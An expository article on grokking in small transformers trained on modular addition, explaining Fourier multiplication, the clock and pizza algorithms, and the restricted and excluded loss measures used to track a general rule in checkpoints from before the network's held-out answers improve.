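# Grokking progress measures and the rule a network followed before its behaviour showed it

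## Grokking and the question of which rule a half-trained network follows

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network learns to answer its training examples correctly early on but keeps failing on other examples until much later, often after many times as much training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*, a study of very small networks at OpenAI. Much of the later interest has been in the long middle stretch, when the network's behaviour suggests that it has only memorized the training examples. Researchers who examined the insides of networks from that stretch reported that a general method was already forming. It is hard to say whether such a network was already following the general rule, because people mean different things by that claim.

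A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, to complete operation tables. Each table has a row for every *a*, a column for every *b*, and the result of combining *a* and *b* in each cell. They picked a random fraction of the cells for training and kept the rest for testing. They represented every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

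Power and colleagues' most dramatic case was division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Accuracy on the training cells was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other cells barely moved until step 100,000 and reached the same level only near step one million. The delay depends on the settings. When a network was trained on a larger share of the table, the two accuracies tended to rise together. In another table, with only 25 to 30% of the cells used for training, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. For some operations, the networks never generalized within the training allowed.

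Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from tasks like those of Power and colleagues. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in older statistical methods such as linear regression. Researchers still favour arithmetic for studying grokking because the right answers are known and the whole set of possible questions is small.

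### The task and the network

Modular addition is the most closely studied task. Adding modulo 113 means taking the ordinary sum and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. So 70 + 50 = 120 becomes 7, much as five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Power and colleagues point out that, because the symbols are arbitrary, addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) are the same task under different names, and no network could distinguish them. A claim that one of these networks "adds" is therefore about the pattern of the table, not what the symbols stand for.

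Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how the internal parts of a network of this kind produce its outputs, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Their main network adds modulo 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it on 30% of these and tested it on the rest, the held-out pairs. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an independent repetition of the set-up, gives the training set as 3,830 pairs, which leaves 8,939 held out.

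The network is a one-layer transformer. It takes *a*, *b* and an equals sign as input and outputs 113 numbers, called logits, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit counts as the network's answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which that answer is right. Random guessing would be right on about 1/113 of pairs, a little under 1%, or about 79 of the held-out pairs.

Accuracy registers only which logit came first. Training works on a finer quantity, the loss, which also depends on the margin. The logits ℓ first become probabilities:

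$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j=0}^{112} e^{\ell_j}}$$

The loss on a pair is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct answer, and researchers report the average over many pairs. Spreading probability evenly over all 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73, and a higher loss requires confident wrong answers. A loss of one millionth means that the correct answer gets practically all the probability. Loss can change considerably while accuracy stays the same, which matters for any attempt to detect progress before the answers improve.

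Nanda and colleagues trained their networks for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. Each update used all the pairs at once, so the weights changed once per epoch. They added strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update regardless of the examples. At their settings the shrinkage is 0.1% per epoch, so a weight that the training examples did nothing to sustain would halve in about 700 epochs. This steadily pushes the network toward solutions that need only small weights. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, their networks memorized the training pairs and never generalized to new ones.

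Researchers can re-examine such a run because they keep checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved at particular points in training. 575-lab kept one every 100 epochs. Loading a checkpoint restores the network as it was at that point, so researchers can test it on any input or remove any part of it.

Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, loaded the run's saved weights and plotted the losses. Training loss fell below one millionth in just over 1,000 epochs. Held-out loss stayed flat or rose slightly until shortly before epoch 10,000, then dropped steeply and fell below one millionth at around epoch 14,000. In 575-lab's separate run, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, while held-out accuracy stayed near chance for thousands of epochs and passed 90% at epoch 10,017. The plateau is the period when the network gets training answers right but still gets held-out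 answers wrong.

### The plateau checkpoint

The plateau checkpoint, from Nanda and colleagues' main network at about epoch 9,000, is a good test case because, by their account, the steep fall in held-out loss begins only some 400 epochs later. It answers the training pairs correctly but mostly fails on held-out pairs, though Nanda and colleagues describe accuracy on the plateau as "low" without giving an exact figure.

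Further testing cannot settle which function this checkpoint computes, though it might for most networks, because a laptop can already run the checkpoint on all 12,769 possible inputs. The resulting table of answers matches addition on the training pairs but differs from it on most of the others. Each of the 8,939 pairs outside the training set can take any of 113 values, so 113^8,939 different tables, a number with more than 18,000 digits, agree with addition on every training pair. Addition is one of these tables and the checkpoint's is another. Anyone who judges by answers alone should therefore say that the network was computing that other function at epoch 9,000 and began computing addition later.

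The network's internals, however, suggest that it was learning the general method before its behaviour showed it. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the finished network uses, which turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, and then measured how far earlier checkpoints had got with it. They report that the machinery for it was in place well before the held-out answers improved. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier write-up of the same work, also describes steady progress toward the general method while test performance showed almost no sign of it.

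Both descriptions can be true of one set of weights, because different parts of a network can push the same logit in different directions. As an invented example, suppose that (70, 50) is a held-out pair and that the general method raises the logit for 7 by five points. If leftover memorization raises the logit for 31 by nine, the network answers 31. Nanda and Lieberum explain the plateau in roughly this way. They speculate that even a partial memorizing solution does very badly on unseen pairs, so test loss stays high until most of the memorization is gone.

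In a simpler setting the same possibility can be worked out exactly. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model that sorts examples into two classes. Each example has one faint feature that fixes its class, and many random features that carry no information about it but can still help the model fit a finite training set. Accuracy on new examples comes out as

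$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

Here θ is the contribution of the informative feature, ‖*w*‖ is the overall size of the weights on the random ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from one half at zero toward one. When θ is at its ideal value of 1, accuracy is 54% with ‖*w*‖ at 10, barely better than chance, and 98% with ‖*w*‖ at 0.5. The informative feature contributes the same amount in both cases, and only the amount of noise added to it differs. Gning and Dohmatob therefore treat fitting the training data, learning the useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as "distinct events". Their model has the useful feature built into its input, so it can't show what happened inside a transformer that had to construct its method. It does show that poor test answers are weak evidence that the method is missing.

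The plateau checkpoint may have been following the strange function defined by its actual answers, or it may have been following addition, using a method whose output something else in the network was masking. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about people when he asked what makes it true that someone meant addition and not another function that agrees with it on every sum they have done so far. With a network, we have the advantage of being able to inspect every weight, but it is not obvious that doing so answers the question.

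### What "the rule came first" can mean

The claim "the rule was there before the behaviour" combines at least three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the rule was *present*, meaning that the parts of the general method already existed in the checkpoint's weights. The test is to remove everything else and see whether what remains gives the right sums on held-out pairs. Presence alone proves little, because a network's internals can contain something from which an outside observer could compute the sum, even though the network's own answers do not depend on it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of work from 2016 to 2019 that catalogued what information researchers could extract from networks, and they warn that drawing conclusions from the presence of such information still requires care.

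A stronger claim is that the checkpoint *used* the rule, meaning that these parts drove at least some of its answers. Removing the parts and seeing which answers get worse tests this claim. On the plateau, the test should use the training pairs, because most held-out answers are already wrong and accuracy on them has little room to fall. A correct answer to a training pair looks the same whether the network memorised it or calculated it, so the two can only be distinguished by removing the parts.

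The third claim is that the rule was *settled*, meaning that further training from that point was bound to end in it. One could test this by restarting training from the checkpoint many times, varying whatever might have gone differently, and checking whether every run ends in that rule. A rule can be in use without being settled. For example, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows a small network, trained on modular addition without weight decay, that began to generalize and then switched to memorizing.

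Whether a network's rule was already settled also depends on how specifically the rule is described. 575-lab ran its modulo-113 training twice with the same settings, random seed and split of the pairs. One run ended with four wave frequencies in its version of the angle method and perfect accuracy, the other with five frequencies and 99.84% accuracy. 575-lab attributes the difference to tiny rounding effects in the graphics processor, which grew over 40,000 updates. Since both runs ended with a form of the angle method, the network might have been bound to add by angles without being bound to use particular frequencies.

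It is also not enough that the outcome is settled, because a network that is certain to learn a rule may not be following it yet. Nanda and colleagues trained their main set-up from five different random starts, and all five runs ended in grokking. The outcome may therefore have been close to certain at epoch 0, when the weights were still random numbers, and it would be strange to say that those numbers were following the rule for addition.

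## Identifying the rule the finished network uses

A researcher has to know what a method is before recognizing early traces of it. The plateau checkpoint has more than 200,000 weights, and nobody can tell from a single weight whether it helps carry out a general method for addition or store memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore began by studying the network at the end of training, when it answers nearly every pair correctly.

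Knowing the general type of method would not have been enough to tell which frequencies to look for at epoch 9,000. Four other networks, trained on the same set-up from different random starts, arrived at the same kind of method, but each used its own three or four wave frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The main network uses five of the 56 available frequencies, a choice with about 3.8 million possibilities, and only the finished network shows which five. Because a measurement made this way uses information from later in training, it needs checks against hindsight bias.

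### Fourier multiplication step by step

Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication. It places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. For a frequency *k*, the number *n* sits at the angle *w*ₖ*n*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. At frequency 1, the numbers run once around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. At frequency 14, each number sits 14/113 of a turn after the previous one, so the numbers fill the same 113 positions in a different order, with neighbours on the circle differing by 8. The main network's key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

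The method starts in the embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into 128 numbers. For each key frequency, the embedding gives the position of *a* on the circle as cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*), and likewise for *b*.

The middle of the network then combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using identities from school trigonometry. Write θ for *w*ₖ*a* and φ for *w*ₖ*b*, so that θ + φ is *w*ₖ(*a*+*b*), the angle of the sum:

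$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

The network needs no separate step to take the remainder after dividing by 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place. Multiplication is harder, since most operations in a neural network only add up weighted numbers, but two components can supply it. Attention copies information from the positions of *a* and *b* to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on *a* and *b*, so its output contains products of the two. The next layer has 512 neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Replacing negative totals with zero can also produce approximate products.

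Finally, the output weights compare the position of the sum with the position of every candidate answer *c*:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

Here cos(*w*ₖ*c*) and sin(*w*ₖ*c*) are fixed for each candidate, so weighted addition is enough. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The logit for *c* adds up these values over the key frequencies, each with its own weight α:

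$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k \in \{14,35,41,42,52\}} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

For example, 70 + 50 equals 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 70 is at 242.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.468, −0.884), and 50 is at 70.1 degrees, with coordinates (0.341, 0.940). The first identity gives (−0.468)(0.341) − (−0.884)(0.940), or about 0.67, and the second gives about −0.74. These are the coordinates of the point at 312.2 degrees, the position of 7 at this frequency.

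Frequency 14 alone would barely separate the right answer, 7, from some wrong ones. The candidate 15, at distance 8 from 7, scores 0.998 against 1, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 7 totals 5 and 15 totals about 1.4. The next-highest totals after 7 are then about 2.6 each, for 23 and 104, both at distance 16.

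Strictly speaking, one frequency would be enough to get every answer right, since the right answer always scores highest. But the margin at frequency 14 is only about 0.0015. To bring the loss down to one millionth, a network would have to multiply that cosine by roughly 9,400, whereas with five equal frequencies a factor of about 6 will do. Weight decay therefore favours the second solution. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found single-frequency networks only rarely, at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. They also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose *m* frequencies are drawn at random for a modulus *n*. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer trails the right one by more than δ*m* if

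$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For modulus *n* = 113, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a score more than 0.4 above that of every wrong answer. The number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, which is consistent with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their networks.

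### The evidence that the network works this way

The formulas describe a method that would work, but showing that the trained network uses it requires separate evidence. Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence, and the later ones are harder to explain away.

The network's weights and activity are periodic. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and a list of 113 numbers without any pattern needs all 56 frequencies. The embedding has substantial weight on only six, and the same waves recur in the attention, the neurons and the logits. This strongly suggests that the network uses angles, but it doesn't show what the network does with the waves. Inspecting only the embedding would also overcount the frequencies the network relies on, because one of the six plays no significant part in later stages.

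The output weights have the form that the last step requires. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits with a residual under 0.55% of its size, although the map could contain as many as 113 independent patterns. Nanda and colleagues then measured what the neurons contribute to each of the ten patterns. A plain cosine or sine of *w*ₖ(*a*+*b*) accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance in each contribution. The logit formula above, with five fitted weights, accounts for 95% of the variance in all 1.44 million logits.

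Most individual neurons also fit this account. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance, and these neurons connect to the outputs only through waves of that same frequency. The other 79 fit less well, so the account doesn't fully describe the network at the level of individual neurons.

The ablations are the strongest evidence, because a formula can fit the network's activity well and still miss what matters to its answers. When the researchers replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas, loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, loss fell by 70%, from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one key frequency raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed the ten patterns from the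 neurons' output, loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer equal probability. In the four networks trained from other random starts, removing the key frequencies gave losses between 6.5 and 11.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, caution that damage to one part of a network can disturb the rest, so a drop in performance does not by itself show what that part did. Here there is also evidence from the opposite test, in which the network still gives the right answers when only the key frequencies are kept. The finished network's answers on unseen pairs therefore depend on waves in *a*+*b* at five known frequencies. The ablations provide less evidence about how the network produces those waves, and researchers disagree about that.

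### A function or an algorithm

"The rule" can mean the function, which is the complete table of right answers, or the algorithm, which is the procedure that produces them. A stored list of 12,769 answers and a network that adds angles compute the same function by different algorithms. Millière and Buckner place this kind of reverse-engineering at the algorithmic level, a term from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the steps it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps.

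Trained networks may also differ in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues. The other had fixed attention, which mixed the two inputs in the same proportions every time and could not multiply them. Both reached perfect accuracy. The first network added angles, a method the researchers called the clock. The second used a different method, which they called the pizza.

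The pizza method also places *a* and *b* on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies toward 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies toward 8, exactly opposite. All three pairs add up to 4 on a twelve-hour clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the method works out the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. It needs absolute values rather than products, and neurons that cut off at zero can easily compute absolute values.

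This method has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 5 and 11 sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the two pairs have different sums. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The weakness shows up as an extra factor in the logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

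The factor shrinks toward zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect by restricting the embedding to one circle at a time. In the fixed-attention network, the clock formula then explained about 75% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula about 99%. With one circle, that network answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly. With three, it answered 91.4% correctly, because different circles fail on different pairs. The ordinary-attention network scored 100% with three. The two networks can be distinguished by comparing their logits, but not by comparing their final answers.

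Their survey also weakens any claim that every network solves the task with circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that passed a strict test of circularity, and only around 10% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work. But Nanda and colleagues report a version of Fourier multiplication in every generalizing network they trained with weight decay. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven studies for it, including Zhong and colleagues'. The strict circularity test may explain part of the disagreement. Researchers have examined the main network directly, so the evidence that it uses circles doesn't depend on how common they are in other networks.

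Even the contrast between clock and pizza is in dispute. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed all the neurons of one frequency together, using their values just before the cut-off at zero. Over 99% of the variation lay along the two directions that the pizza method predicts. This held for networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof assumes that each first-layer neuron receives a simple sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, an assumption they support with measurements across hundreds of trained networks.

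This complicates the account of the middle step but doesn't overturn the evidence about the finished modulo-113 network. Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the neurons' output after the cut-off, which can turn a sum of waves into products. They also found that only two of the four attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, compute products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The neurons must therefore supply the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, as in the pizza method. Yet the waves in *a*+*b* at those three frequencies are cleaner than the pizza formula allows. With a pure pizza factor, a plain wave could explain at most about 81% of the variance, whereas the measured values are 93% to 97%. The main network seems to match neither description exactly.

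McCracken and colleagues propose that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The theorem can't apply literally to 113, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. Instead, they suggest, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that lie close together on its circle. With groups of five, frequency 14 narrows 70 + 50 to 7, 15, 23, 104 and 112, and frequency 35 narrows it to 7, 36, 49, 78 and 91. The answer is 7, the only number in both groups.

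McCracken and colleagues found neurons that fit this template across many training settings and in networks of up to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted. The template fits so many networks partly because it is broad. They acknowledge that their proof that neurons respond to such groups is short because they defined the groups to match what wave-like neurons do. The template still excludes a stored list of answers, so fitting it shows more than that the network adds correctly. They place the template at Marr's level of the problem solved, but it seems to fit better between that level and the detailed steps, as a family of algorithms.

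### Which level each claim needs

If we judge the plateau checkpoint by its answers alone, the claim that it already computed addition is only about which answer it gives for each input. That claim is false, because the checkpoint makes errors on held-out pairs.

To test whether the rule was present and whether the checkpoint used it, a researcher has to know which parts of the algorithm to keep or remove. This requires knowing the five key frequencies, but not whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Restricted loss and excluded loss, the two measures that Nanda and colleagues apply to earlier checkpoints, keep or delete waves in the logits regardless of how the network produced them. A good score on either would therefore support a claim about angle-based addition in general, but would not show exactly how the network performs the middle step.

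The claim that the rule was settled can be about the function, the algorithm or the particular frequencies. 575-lab's two runs suggest that it may be true of some of these and not others.

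## Measuring that rule in earlier checkpoints

Once researchers know the five key frequencies, they can measure how well the plateau checkpoint does with only the waves in *a*+*b* at those frequencies, and how badly it does without them. Nanda and colleagues made both measurements throughout training and call them progress measures, a term from Barak and colleagues (2022) for a quantity that improves smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and has a causal link to that change.

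### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain in its logits. Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs when the key frequencies are gone and everything else remains. For any checkpoint, the calculation goes like this:

1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs and record the 113 logits for each pair. For any one candidate answer, such as 7, this gives a grid of 113 × 113 numbers, with a row for each *a* and a column for each *b*.
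2. Rewrite each grid as a sum of waves, using a two-dimensional Fourier transform. Each term in the sum is a function of *a* multiplied by a function of *b*. There are 113 functions to choose from for each input (a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines), which makes 12,769 possible products. The rewriting loses no information.
3. For restricted loss, set every term to zero except the constant and the terms that belong to the key frequencies. For excluded loss, set the key-frequency terms to zero and keep all the others.
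4. Turn the remaining waves back into logits, convert the logits to probabilities, and work out the loss in the usual way.

The trigonometric identities determine which terms belong to a key frequency. With θ for *w*ₖ*a* and φ for *w*ₖ*b*, the cosine and sine of θ + φ need four products:

$$\cos\theta\cos\varphi,\quad \sin\theta\sin\varphi,\quad \sin\theta\cos\varphi,\quad \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

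Five frequencies therefore account for 20 terms. Restricted loss keeps those and the constant, or 21 of the 12,769 terms. Because the procedure changes only the network's output and not its weights, a researcher can repeat it on any saved checkpoint. Balcells loads entry 400 of the main run's public file as the finished network. If the entries are evenly spaced over the 40,000 epochs, entry 90 is the plateau checkpoint.

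The two numbers are easier to interpret if we know what they would be for a network that only memorized and for one that only added. The training pairs were chosen at random, so there is no particular reason for memorized answers to line up with five chosen frequencies. Their contribution should be spread thinly over all 12,769 terms, and deleting 20 terms would remove about 0.16% of that contribution. A pure memorizer's excluded loss would be almost the same as its ordinary training loss. Its restricted loss would be near 4.73, the loss from guessing evenly among all the answers, because hardly any of what it had learned would be left.

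A pure adder would give the opposite result. Its restricted loss would be about as low as its ordinary loss, and its excluded loss would be 4.73 or worse.

The prediction for the memorizer depends on an assumption about how networks memorize, and Nanda and colleagues present it as an expectation, not a theorem. Two of their observations support it. While the main network was memorizing, its excluded loss fell along with its training loss, so it was fitting the training pairs without help from the key frequencies. In a network trained without weight decay, which never generalized, excluded loss never rose. A separate check is still needed because the transform pools all the pairs, so correct answers stored for 30% of them could leave a faint trace in the key waves even if the network only memorized.

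Nanda and colleagues do not say which pairs they used to calculate restricted loss, but the choice probably matters little. In the first write-up of the work, from August 2022, Nanda calculated nearly the same quantity separately on the training and held-out pairs, and the two curves were almost identical.

That agreement is weaker evidence of generalization than it may seem. A wave in *a*+*b* has the same value for every pair with the same sum, so a network stripped down to such waves must give (10, 20) and (14, 16) the same output, even if it trained on only one of them. The measurement itself therefore makes the two curves agree. The level of restricted loss, rather than the agreement, shows whether those outputs are any good.

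A low restricted loss is therefore evidence that a checkpoint contained the rule, and a high excluded loss with a low training loss is evidence that the checkpoint used it.

### Sparsity and the size of the weights

Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that don't require anyone to know the key frequencies. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how unequally a population shares its income. Here the "incomes" are the sizes of the different waves in a set of weights. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are those sizes in increasing order, the coefficient is

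$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\cdot\frac{n-i+\tfrac12}{n}$$

The coefficient is 0 when all the waves are the same size and approaches 1 when a single wave has all the weight. If five of 56 frequencies shared all the weight equally, it would be 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91. The values were lower in one finished network that Nanda and colleagues trained on 40% of the pairs: 0.76 for the embedding and 0.79 for the map from neurons to logits.

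A rising Gini coefficient means the network's weights are becoming concentrated in a few frequencies. It is weaker evidence than restricted or excluded loss, because an embedding could contain a few clean waves that the rest of the network doesn't use.

The other quantity is the sum of the squares of all the weights, which isn't specific to addition. Weight decay constantly reduces it, and little opposes this once the training loss is close to zero. If the weights shrink while the training answers stay correct, the network must have learned a way to produce those answers with smaller weights.

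### Three phases in the main run

On these measures, Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases, followed by a long stable period in which little changes.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls steeply | flat | settles slightly lower |
| Held-out loss | high | flat | falls suddenly |
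| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficient | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | grows | shrinks smoothly | shrinks sharply |

The middle column shows why these measures are needed. For 8,000 epochs neither of the ordinary losses moves much, so someone who watched only those two curves would conclude that training had stalled. Yet during those epochs the network's answers on the training pairs depend increasingly on the key frequencies, and the key frequencies become better at producing right answers by themselves. The weights shrink as this happens, which is why Nanda and colleagues think weight decay is driving the change. They describe the network's behaviour on the training pairs as moving smoothly from memorization to Fourier multiplication.

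Epoch 9,000 falls near the end of circuit formation. Excluded loss has nearly finished rising by then, since it levels off from about epoch 9,400. So the plateau checkpoint's correct answers on the training pairs already depend heavily on the key frequencies, probably almost as much as they ever will. Restricted loss has been falling for some time. Both trends are good evidence that the plateau checkpoint contained the rule and used it on training pairs, though it still failed on most held-out pairs.

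Nanda and colleagues also measured accuracy, as well as loss, with only the key frequencies kept. The edited network did better than the unedited one during training, and they conclude that the network had learned to generalize before it removed the noise that was degrading its answers. They plot this result but give no number for epoch 9,000. They also deleted the five key frequencies one at a time, and again found a gradual change from memorizing to generalizing. Finally, they fitted the logit formula from the finished network to earlier checkpoints and tracked the five weights α. All five grew during training, so the overall trend does not come from one frequency forming early and the other four appearing only at the end.

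These curves also help rule out another explanation of grokking. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022 that, after memorizing, a network drifts at random among the many weight settings that fit the training pairs until it reaches one that generalizes. If so, the progress measures should show no trend for thousands of epochs and then jump. Nanda's 2022 write-up cited the circuit's smooth development as a disproof. Nanda and colleagues, a little more cautiously, took it as an indication that the network did not find the solution by chance. Random drift could still have played some part in starting the circuit, but it is hard to see how it could produce steady progress in one direction over 8,000 epochs.

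### How complete the circuit was at epoch 9,000

Nanda and colleagues' measurements suggest a less orderly process than the names of the phases do. The names suggest that the network finished building the circuit by epoch 9,400 and spent the remaining time removing memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues give the same account when they describe the circuit as formed "well before" grokking.

Restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup. Removing memorized answers from the rest of the logits cannot explain this, because restricted loss already excludes nearly everything outside the key frequencies, so the key waves themselves must have been getting stronger or cleaner. In the 2022 write-up, this improvement was steepest between epochs 8,000 and 12,000, and held-out loss fell most steeply only slightly later, between 9,000 and 13,000. The circuit had existed in some form for thousands of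 epochs, but it seems to have gained much of its strength around the time of the visible change. By those figures, the plateau checkpoint is about 1,000 epochs into the period of fastest improvement.

575-lab examined one component, the embedding, in more detail in a separate run, whose four final frequencies were 34, 21, 44 and 26. For each frequency, 575-lab took the plane in which the numbers should form a circle and measured how much of the variation in that plane was at that frequency. Even a disordered embedding scores around 50%, because the plane is chosen to favour that frequency.

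The four circles formed at different times. Frequency 34 passed 90% at epoch 4,100, less than halfway to the transition at about epoch 10,000. Frequency 21 followed at 8,400, frequency 44 at 9,600, and frequency 26 at 10,300, after most held-out answers were right. So at epoch 9,000, two of the four circles were clean by this standard. Two circles are enough for addition in principle, but the margin is small. If frequencies 34 and 21 had equal weight and nothing else contributed, the right answer would score 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 43 places away, would score about 1.92.

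These four frequencies' combined share of the embedding's variation also rose late in training. It was about 12% at epoch 1,000, when an even spread over 56 frequencies would have given them 7%. It reached 54% at the transition and 92% at the end. Some other frequencies grew only temporarily. Frequency 25, for example, reached 7% at epoch 12,000 and then shrank almost to nothing. A measurement based on the finished network's frequencies leaves these out.

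This is a single run by an independent developer, with different frequencies from the main network. A clean circle in the embedding also does not prove that later layers use it. The run does agree with the main one on the general order of events. Part of the method was in place thousands of epochs before the answers improved, and another part appeared as they improved.

### The four repeat runs

Nanda and colleagues first confirmed that the measurement worked on the four fully trained networks that had started from other random weights. Keeping only each network's own key frequencies lowered its loss from a little over 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the discarded waves had been slightly harmful, as in the main network.

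They then followed the four networks through training. The restricted loss and Gini coefficient curves had much the same shape as in the main run, and the same three phases fitted them all. Memorization ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times.

The results for the four extra runs include restricted loss, which bears on whether the early rule was present, but not excluded loss, which bears on whether the network used it. So the evidence that the network relies on the general method for its training answers during the plateau comes mostly from the main run. It would be surprising if the other four runs differed, given how similar they are in every other respect, and anyone with the saved weights could check.

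These measures are also limited as forecasts. All five networks finished memorizing together but generalized at different times, so the end of memorization did not indicate when each would generalize. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. A steadily falling restricted loss means that the network is getting closer, but nobody knows what value the loss has to reach.

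### Why the right answers did not appear sooner

Leftover memorization can outweigh a working circuit on an unseen pair. For example, the held-out pair (60, 80) sums to 27 modulo 113. With invented numbers for the plateau, if the generalizing circuit adds 6 to the logit for 27, the memorizing component adds 9 to the logit for a wrong answer such as 88, and all the other logits are 0, the network answers 88.

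Suppose that after cleanup, the circuit adds 12 to the score of the right answer, 27, and the memorizing component adds 1 to the score of the wrong one. The network now answers 27.

On a training pair, both components raise the logit for the correct answer. For (15, 30), before cleanup, the circuit adds 6 to the logit for 45 and the memorizing component, which training has fitted to this pair, adds 9, for a total of 15. After cleanup, the circuit adds 12 and the memorizing component adds 1, for a total of 13. The network answers 45 with great confidence both times, but most of the logit now comes from the circuit instead of the memorizing component. A network can therefore change its method over thousands of epochs without changing its answers on the training data.

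The table gives the losses for these invented numbers. It adds an earlier stage, just after memorization, when the circuit contributes nothing and the memorizing component contributes 15.

| Stage | Circuit | Memorizing component | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After memorization | 0 | 15 | 0.00003 | 15 | 4.73 | 0.00003 |
| On the plateau | 6 | 9 | 0.00003 | 3.06 | 0.245 | 0.014 |
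| After cleanup | 12 | 1 | 0.00025 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 3.74 |

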